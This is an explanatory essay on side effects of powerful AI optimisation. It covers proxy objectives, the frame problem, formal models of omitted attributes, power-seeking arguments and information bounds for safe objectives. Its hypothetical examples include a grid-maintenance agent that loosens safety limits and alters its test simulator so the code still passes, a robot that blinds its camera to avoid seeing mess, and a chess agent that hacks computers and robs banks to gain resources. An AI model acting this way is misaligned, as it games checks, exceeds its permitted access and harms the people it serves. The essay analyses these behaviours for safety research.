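# Side Effects of Powerful Optimisation Processes and the Difficulty of Guaranteeing Their Absence

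## What optimisation processes and side effects are

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, a side effect is a change in the world that results from pursuing an objective but is not part of it. Most side effects are trivial and some are welcome. Researchers began studying them because a system that is very good at reaching its objectives may change a great deal along the way, and its designers may have no reliable way to show beforehand that the changes will be harmless. The problem is not specific to one way of building AI, so writers often use the broad term "optimisation process".

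### Optimisation processes

An optimisation process is anything that searches among possible actions or designs and selects those that score highly on some criterion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the idea in *Optimization* (2008) with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would give a vehicle of any kind. Whoever produces a Corolla has hit a tiny target in an enormous space. Yudkowsky proposed to measure the power of the process by the smallness of the target:

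power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A process that lands in the best millionth of the possibilities exerts about 20 bits of optimisation power. The formula leaves out effort, and one reader objected that a blind search through every possibility would usually score highest. In his essay, Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation, meaning optimisation power divided by the resources used. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly outside small, formal problems.

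Natural selection is an optimisation process without a mind. Mutations arise by chance, and those that help an organism reproduce tend to persist. Over a few billion years, the accumulated mutations have produced animals such as rabbits.

Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a more familiar case. It searched the tree of possible moves for winning positions. An opponent could not foresee its moves but could foresee that it would probably win. Yudkowsky treats it as a practical sign of optimisation when the end is easier to predict than the steps. Such a process can also far exceed human skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the best chess program of 2024 a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882. That gap implies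 an expected score of 98.8% for the program.

The most important case here is an AI agent carrying out a task. An agent is typically a language model that can also run commands, edit files and operate other software. In SWE-bench, one of the tests used in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a fault report from a software project and changes the code. Automatic checks called unit tests then show whether the repair works. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, but an agent on a real computer can also delete a folder or overload a server, whether or not its task involves either.

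An optimisation process ranks outcomes by a criterion called its objective. Engineers often write the objective as a reward function, which assigns points to different events. Training then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, until the policy earns a high reward.

Designers rarely write down everything they care about. A proxy objective is the objective they give the system, or the one it learns, as opposed to everything they want. Passing unit tests is a proxy because the people who maintain the software also want readable code and an undamaged server. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents, measures the gap between the proxy and what the designers want by using two scores. In one world, the reward depends only on whether the agent reaches a goal square. A separate performance score, hidden from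 the agent, deducts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, because neither move is reversible.

### The robot and the vase

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

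Suppose the direct route breaks the vase and takes ten seconds, the route around it takes eleven, and the reward falls slightly with each second. The vase itself doesn't affect the reward, so an agent maximising reward would break it to save one second, even if it were a priceless antique. As Amodei and colleagues write, an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. A very small gain on the task can then outweigh any amount of damage elsewhere.

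The designers can subtract points for breaking the vase, but they then have to think of everything else the robot might damage in the room, such as an electrical socket it could short out or walls it could scrape. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They think the designer's objective should have been closer to "do the task subject to common-sense constraints", but nobody knows how to express common sense as a formula.

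Side effects are not bad by definition. Amodei and colleagues point out that there is no reason to avoid a side effect everyone likes; they want to prevent what economists call negative externalities, meaning harm to people outside a transaction. They expect side effects to be negative on average because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. Whether a side effect is acceptable also depends on context. Breaking a vase is acceptable when a life is at stake, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) also distinguishes side effects by severity, separating those that threaten safety from those that are merely unwelcome, because most of the remedies it reviews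 address only the latter.

Physics rules out optimisation without side effects. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines setting a switch to "on" without knowing its initial position. The second law of thermodynamics requires this to move at least one bit of disorder elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat. People accept this because they care about the switch and not the photon. In general, optimisation puts the variables people care about in order and moves disorder into others. Safety therefore has to mean the absence of *harmful* side effects, and someone has to specify which those are.

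### The frame problem

In AI, the difficulty of listing an action's effects is known as the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969 as a puzzle in logic about what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. From these rules alone, a logical system cannot conclude that a blue object is still blue after someone moves it. The programmer has to add a rule saying so, and a similar rule for nearly every other pairing of an action with a property. With M actions and N properties, the total approaches M × N, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties require almost a hundred thousand rules about what does not change. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalising the default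 assumption that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they have changed.

Philosophers took up the wider problem of how any reasoner can tell which consequences of an action are worth checking. The problem remains open on some views of the mind. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett told a story about three robots, each with a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still adding items to its list of things to ignore when its bomb goes off.

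In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) call avoiding side effects a version of the frame problem, because each action has many effects and designers cannot practically penalise all the bad ones. Amodei and colleagues mention the connection only in a footnote. Their caution is reasonable, because predicting what an action will change is a separate task from knowing which changes matter to people. Dennett's first robot failed at prediction, and better reasoning would have saved its battery. The robot with the box may correctly predict that it will break the vase and still do so, because the prediction does not affect its reward.

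### Four kinds of unwanted result

People often use "side effect" for any bad thing an AI system does, so the term covers at least four different things that need different remedies.

In the narrowest and clearest sense, a side effect is a by-product of a plan, like the broken vase. Breaking the vase does not itself help the robot, and a route that avoided the vase would have worked almost as well.

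Harm can also be a means to the goal. Suppose the robot's battery runs low and it takes the charger from somebody's electric wheelchair. The plan depends on the owner losing the charger, so a small change to it would not remove the conflict. Resources are the main example, since energy, money and computing power help with almost any task. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia, describes the general pattern, in which agents with widely different goals can arrive at very similar strategies. One can therefore sometimes guess what a system will take without knowing its goal.

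Gaming the measure is a third phenomenon. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore shuts off its camera. Turner and colleagues cite a real case in which a system rewarded for progress in a race collected points at the checkpoints and did not finish the course. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define such behaviour as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Unlike in the vase example, where the box still arrives, the task itself goes undone. The boundary between gaming and by-products is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues offer King Midas as an example of gaming, but he is at least as good an example of a by-product, because he received all the gold he wanted and lost what his wish had left out.

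Plain incompetence accounts for many failures of today's systems. Shah and colleagues describe an agent running a power grid that is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how much AI error is of a haphazard kind. They put the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

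error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, which recurs in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. In models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose (a noisy trend). The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

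That result is less direct evidence about side effects than it may seem. A model that makes the same mistake every time is scored as pure bias, even though it has no goal of its own. More importantly, the coding experiment counts only failed unit tests, so an agent that passed every test while deleting an unrelated folder would be scored as making no errors.

Discussions of the side effects of powerful optimisation usually cover by-products and harmful means. Both can occur even when the system fully succeeds at its stated task, so a designer who checks only for success will miss them. Gaming and incompetence are different because the designers do not get what they wanted.

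Misuse is separate from all four. Shah and colleagues define it as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm, as when a hacker has it attack a power station. They use "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and "mistake" for cases where it causes harm without knowing. A broken vase could be either misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the robot foresaw the breakage, and Shah and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Distinguishing misuse from the other dangers matters in practice because a remedy for one can make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that does what people want will also do what people with terrible aims want.

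### Indifference, not malice

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, published an early and compact statement of the concern, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", the paper notes that human survival depends on scarce resources for which an AI system might have other uses. A superintelligent system with access to data networks and robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found uses for that energy that served its goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive. The paper distinguishes this from the robot rebellions of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their masters. As with the robot and the vase, the harm would require no hostility.

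The overview is only a few pages long and gives no probability for this outcome. Its argument depends heavily on a premise taken from earlier work, that many AI systems will tend towards maximising some goal. Hägele and colleagues question that premise for language models, which they argue are not initially optimisers and have to be trained to act like them. Developers do train them that way, so the objection is more about how thoroughly a system optimises than whether it optimises at all.

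The larger argument about side effects consists of three claims, and the 2010 overview already contains material for each:

1. Capable systems change a great deal.
2. Objectives omit most of what matters to people.
3. Nobody can easily assure that harm will be absent.

The claim that powerful systems will make large changes rests on the idea that ambitious goals require them. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to alter its environment radically because its goals would give it reasons to and its abilities would let it. One can reply that skill also brings precision, since an expert mover breaks fewer vases than a clumsy one. Whether a more capable system has more or fewer side effects depends on what its objective gives it reason to be careful of.

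On omission, the overview holds that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity by looking inward. It therefore favours systems that learn values by observing and questioning people over systems with a fixed list of imperatives. If such learning worked well enough, the claim about omission would lose much of its force. The argument also needs a link between leaving something out and damaging it, because omission alone does not produce harm. Amodei and colleagues make this link informally when they remark that disturbances tend to spoil what people have arranged, and later work makes it mathematically with a model of omitted attributes. Other researchers have tried to avoid listing values altogether by using impact measures, which are formulas that penalise large changes of any kind.

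Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that nobody could establish by inspecting Deep Blue's program that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They hoped for strong guarantees of the same kind about what an AI system is trying to do, but conceded that the final outcome can't be guaranteed. This is a problem for side effects, because they are part of the outcome. A proof that the robot is trying only to move the box would not show that the vase is safe. The overview adds that a self-modifying system, which rewrites its own code, might make a million changes in sequence, and every one would have to avoid catastrophe.

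## Why an objective that omits something tends to damage it

A robot that is indifferent to a vase could miss it as easily as hit it, so omission alone does not explain the damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation. If the things people value compete for limited resources, a system can raise its score by taking resources from whatever the score leaves out.

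Their model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes, one for each thing a person cares about. The person's true utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so nobody can keep raising everything at once. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The person can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy objective omits some of the attributes. The robot moves the world through possible states and raises the proxy as far as it can. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot searches.

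### Three goods and one budget

Suppose people value three goods, a, b and c, which share a budget of 12 units:

a + b + c ≤ 12

true utility = ln(a) + ln(b) + ln(c)

proxy = ln(a) + ln(b)

The natural logarithm, ln, gives each good diminishing returns: going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 4 to 8. The proxy leaves out c, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure it. A robot maximising the proxy might pass through these four allocations:

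| Allocation (a, b, c) | Budget used | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 4) | 8 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 12 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| (5.9, 5.9, 0.2) | 12 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

At the start, 4 units of the budget are idle, and the robot spends them on a and b without reducing c. This raises both the proxy and true utility by 1.39. The robot has now reached the best possible allocation, since an equal split is optimal when all three goods have the same diminishing returns. Anyone who tested the robot only up to this point would conclude that the proxy works.

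From then on, every extra unit of a or b has to come out of c. The move to (5, 5, 2) adds 0.45 to the proxy but lowers ln(c) by 0.69, a net loss of about 0.25. The last move adds only 0.33 to the proxy and lowers ln(c) by 2.30.

The last gain in the proxy causes a large loss in true utility because the marginal value of each good is 1 divided by the amount people already have. At (4, 4, 4), that is 0.25 for all three goods. At (5.9, 5.9, 0.2), it is about 0.17 for a and 5 for c, so the robot gives up something roughly thirty times as valuable as what it gets. It continues because the proxy gives c no value. From this point the proxy can rise by only 0.03, to its maximum of ln(36), or about 3.58, while true utility falls without limit as c approaches zero.

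Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. They include revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality in the proxy. They leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of these attributes.

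### When the damage has no limit

The paper first proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If one were above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Optimisation is certain to drive true utility below any level one cares to name only under two further conditions:

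- **Extreme changes are impossible or bad.** For every utility level u, the states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and are worth at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. This excludes an endless series of acceptable trades in which more and more of a makes up for less and less of c.
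- **Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.** For each level u there is a threshold, and if the attribute's lower bound is beneath it, full optimisation brings true utility down to u or lower.

The budget example shows why the lower bound matters. If a law kept c at 1 or above, the robot would stop at (5.5, 5.5, 1), where true utility is 3.41. That is well below the maximum of 4.16 but above the starting value of 2.77.

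Diminishing returns help to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. Suppose that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one more unit never approach zero. Then the set is compact if each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. The three goods meet these conditions, with sensitivities of 1/a, 1/b and 1/c.

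Sven Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak on its own to show that people will end up worse off, because a high enough lower bound can prevent that. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, and optimising a proxy can do harm even when such a limit exists.

Neth's Actual Balance condition holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. With c's lower bound at 1, Actual Balance fails for a robot starting at (2, 2, 4) and holds for one starting at (4, 4, 4). The outcome therefore depends on how good things already are, which fits the view of Amodei and colleagues that disturbances tend to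 do harm.

Neth's condition is easier to believe than compactness, but it supports a milder conclusion, that people end up worse off than today, though not arbitrarily badly off. Both results concern the long run, and neither shows how soon the decline begins.

### Including everything but weighing it wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a complete list of attributes may not solve the problem. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then deploy it. The agent's values count as catastrophic if, whatever the optimisation method, human value falls to its lowest level as the agent's optimising power grows without limit.

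One version of the test requires the agent to want more of every attribute that people want more of, but lets it trade them off at different rates than people do. Cross and colleagues assume that the attributes can't grow without limit, and look at the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people would hate even one of these states, some agent that passes the test will steer towards it. In their example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

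The damage depends on the size of the error. If the proxy in the budget example gives c half its proper weight, the robot chooses (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), and true utility is 4.01, close to the maximum. If the proxy gives c a hundredth of its proper weight, the robot chooses about (5.97, 5.97, 0.06), and true utility drops to 0.76.

Another version of the test limits the share of states on which the agent and people may disagree. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent controlling two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. The agent is wrong about only one state in four, but it will aim for that state. If people regard no state as perfect, the test can exclude every such agent only by allowing no errors. A junction with 30 switches has over a billion settings,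 and misjudging one of them would be enough to cause the same problem.

If the world varies continuously, some catastrophic values satisfy even an extremely strict limit on disagreement. The proof takes human values and adds a spike at the worst state, thin enough to stay within the limit. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these are not particularly natural values for an agent. Their results show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which values training tends to produce, and the model includes none. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead examines how much information a safe objective would have to contain.

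### Why unrelated goals draw on the same resources

The three goods compete because they are assumed to share a budget. An older argument gives a reason to expect competition even between goals that seem unrelated. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have a drive to acquire resources, where a "drive" is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

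The argument is clearest for a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its search, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that this harmless-looking goal gives the robot reasons to break into computers and rob banks. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and Omohundro points out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that the robot has no built-in concern for the people it hurts in getting them. In the terms of the 2021 model, other people's computers and savings are attributes that the chess objective omits.

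A simple inequality supports part of this:

best result attainable with more options ≥ best result attainable with fewer options

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this holds only when the additional options have no drawbacks. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke other people to respond. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some formal support for the argument, but calls the connection tenuous because the argument treats money, energy and computing power as useful for every possible end.

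Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI systems will care so little about people that they would accept humanity's complete loss of power to gain more resources.

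This is a good objection to the claim that almost any goal is dangerous, and the budget example partly supports it, since halving the weight on c did little harm. The objection is weaker against an objective that leaves something out entirely. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have such objectives, partly because language models understand morality well. When asked by Thorstad whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. Its answer is evidence of what the model knows, but only weak evidence of what an agent would do under strong pressure to complete a task.

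### Whether valued things always compete

In the 2021 model, reducing any omitted attribute frees resources for increasing the attributes in the proxy. This is often false in ordinary life. A robot moving a box gains nothing by damaging a painting on the far wall. Some goods also support each other, so a factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against relying on this kind of mutual support. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people while that is the best way to get more digits. If it later expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, it will stop cooperating at once. The factory owner's concern for the workers may likewise end if machines can replace them. Competition is therefore a poor description of many small tasks, but it better describes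 a system powerful enough to find other uses for whatever people depend on.

Competition doesn't always cause harm either. Neth gives an example in which two features share a fixed total, one is always worth twice as much as the other, and the proxy contains only the more valuable one. Maximising the proxy then also maximises true utility. The damage in the budget example depends on c becoming more valuable as it becomes scarcer.

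### Goals that can be satisfied

Diminishing returns in the robot's own objective do not stop it from taking more. The proxy in the budget example has diminishing returns, but ln(a) never stops rising, so taking a little more always increases the proxy.

Suppose instead that the proxy has a ceiling and gives no further credit once a and b have each reached 4. At (4, 4, 4), the robot has no reason to take anything from c, but it has no reason to protect c either, because (4, 4, 0.2) gets the same score. A ceiling therefore still allows careless side effects, like the broken vase.

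Uncertainty can bring back the motive for taking resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less expected value than the last, but the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected value. This assumes that the agent gives up nothing it values by checking. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to gather resources or that face equally powerful competitors.

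An AI system with many goals would never be fully satisfied if even one of them were endless. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares a person's need for oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, with a wish to improve the world, which may have no end. Nothing fully satisfies a person who has both preferences.

Some researchers still hope to make use of satiable preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Even if such a system had bad goals, it might choose a modest payment over a risky rebellion. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. It warns that this won't work indefinitely, because there would still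 be a high risk of AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity taking control.

### Two remedies and their costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot take account of the whole state of the world, including what its proxy omits. In the simplest version, the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility. A robot starting at (2, 2, 4) would keep c at 4, raise a and b to 4, and stop at the best allocation.

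This rule is hard to implement because the robot must preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising changes to the overall state. The rule also prevents worthwhile trades. From (1, 1, 10), the budget leaves no room for improvement unless c falls, which the rule forbids, so the robot can't improve on a true utility of 2.30, although 4.16 is possible.

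The other remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of c for a tiny gain in a. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as its proxy gains require. Under this assumption, small increases in a proxy that contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities also increase true utility. At (5, 5, 2), a small increase in c adds utility at a rate of 0.5 per unit, compared with 0.2 for a or b, so optimising a proxy containing only c would increase true utility for a while. The person must change the proxy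 again before further optimisation starts to reduce true utility. This limits how fast the robot can work, and the robot must not interfere with the updates.

The process converges on the best possible state if the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else constant. This requires utility and the resource limit to be suitably curved, as they are in the budget example.

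Neth objects that the updating strategy depends on knowledge people don't have. To choose each new proxy, they would have to measure every attribute and how much it contributes to true utility, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest alternative is to run the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and try to construct a better one. People would then need only a sense of whether life is improving, although harm may appear late or have some other cause. They must also be able to switch the system off. The proxy rises from 2.77 to 3.22 between (4, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 2), so only someone watching c would know to stop.

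## Whether greater capability makes side effects worse

The robot in the three-goods example does good at first, then harm as it optimises the same proxy objective further. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this pattern is common in complex environments. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how a system reached them. If the designer fixes such an objective in advance, they argue, a capable enough system pursuing it will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains a huge amount of information about what people want.

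### Random behaviour and random objectives

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed objective. An uninformed policy reflects no information about the world or people's preferences. An uninformed objective also reflects none, but the system pursuing it knows exactly how the world works.

A humanoid robot that follows an uninformed policy, such as the output of an untrained neural network, will probably fall over and stay there. But if a superintelligent robot has an uninformed objective, which assigns arbitrary scores to the images from its camera, it will do everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images. The resulting world may look nothing like the present one.

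The true reward of an outcome, meaning its value to the designer, lies between −1 and 1. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve, and roughly represents how good things are before anyone deploys the AI system. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward from pursuing an uninformed objective. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, somewhere between the two. This definition is broader than the ordinary one, because if V† were set at V₀, any loss compared with today would count as a catastrophe.

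The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective depends on the number of outages and whether the software passes regular simulation tests. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it would struggle to produce even one code change that the company accepted. A very competent agent might discover that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit. It might then loosen the limits to reduce the number of outages, and alter the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The agent would score very well, but the grid would be at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

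The company could forbid the agent from changing the limits or the simulator, but both Marklund et al. and Amodei et al. doubt that designers could list every possible failure in advance.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

The paper's first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

D = V† log₂(V† ÷ m) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†) ÷ (1 − m))

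Here r* is the true reward function and r̂ is the proxy. The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true rewards. A designer who sends the agent a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits. The primordial term, m, is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained by pursuing an uninformed objective.

The remaining quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understood the world could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the world might be.

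If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the primordial term is 0.01, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

The minimum then depends on p:

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information | Size as a computer file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | less than 1 byte |
| 1 in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
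| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues explain the division by p with a simplified case. Suppose every outcome belongs to one of a million groups, and only the outcomes in one group are attainable. The designer doesn't know which group that is when writing the objective, but the agent finds out and picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. To be reasonably safe, the objective must therefore tend to rank a safe outcome first in each of the million groups, which takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

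The requirement is therefore much more sensitive to attainability than to the primordial term. Reducing the primordial term a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises D only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits, because m appears inside a logarithm, whereas reducing p a hundredfold multiplies the whole requirement by 100.

Someone who says which of two given outcomes is better supplies at most one bit of information. A large company could pay for 2.3 million such comparisons, but 2.3 trillion would require every person alive to make nearly 300.

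For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them. This illustration probably overstates the requirement, because the theorem concerns only the information about preferences needed to find a safe outcome, not a complete description of one. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, finding one would take less than 7 bits of information. The requirement would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. They may be, since nearly all conceivable records are gibberish, but the paper does not measure how rare they are.

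### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is unrealistic. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that one blackout was bad would have no reason to think that any other blackout was bad.

Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer in a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell, but not at all between cells. The formula stays the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

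That last condition makes a large difference. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the minimum remains 2.3 million bits. But if they are attainable independently, the agent has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the minimum drops below 4 bits. The electricity grid seems closer to the second case. No agent could reproduce a particular day's sensor readings exactly, but an agent that missed one acceptable set of readings could usually reach another. A low minimum would remove this reason for thinking that a short objective can't be safe, though it wouldn't prove that the objective is safe.

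The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world, which is why the objective needs a contingency plan. In the simplified case, a designer who could wait until the agent had found the attainable group would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should keep learning people's preferences while they work, by receiving feedback, asking about outcomes they are unsure of and observing their surroundings. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep updating the proxy, this works only if people can recognise a bad result in time, and a company that saw its outages falling might well tell the grid agent to carry on.

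Designers can score a system's actions directly, rather than judging outcomes alone. They do this when they train a system to imitate people, and they could penalise any change to the grid's safety limits regardless of the outcome. Marklund and colleagues reply that much of the hope for superintelligence depends on rewarding outcomes, because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but the theorems alone don't support so strong a claim, because developers combine rewards for outcomes with training on examples of good conduct. They also concede that a system whose parameters no longer change after training isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it.

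Developers can also check what their training rewards. For its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for training tasks that rewarded changing the wider world or made it useful to gain power. No task scored highly on these criteria, which makes it less likely that training directly taught the model to pursue large-scale goals. Anthropic still considers it possible in theory that rewarding long-term planning on harmless tasks could lead a model to seek power later.

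Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Hägele and colleagues provide evidence that language models often fall short of this. Among attempts at the same coding task, those that took more actions had less consistent errors, although their average scores were similar to those of shorter attempts. They also trained small models of increasing size to copy the steps of a mathematical optimiser. Larger models made smaller errors, but random variation accounted for a larger share of the error.

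These results are evidence against treating current models as perfect maximisers, but they are weaker evidence about future systems, because variance can account for a larger share of error even as total error falls. Combining several attempts also made the models' answers more consistent, so a developer can get more reliable optimisation from an unreliable model.

The theorem concerns an agent that knows the world completely. Even if all its assumptions held, it would not show that each increase in capability makes side effects worse. The harm could appear gradually, or only when the agent's knowledge is nearly complete.

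### Foresight and understanding

Greater capability could also make a system safer. A better engineer would know that the grid's safety limits prevent damage and that the company wants a reliable supply rather than a low number on a report. More capable systems should make fewer prediction errors like the one Dennett's first robot made. Language models also already contain a great deal of information about what people want.

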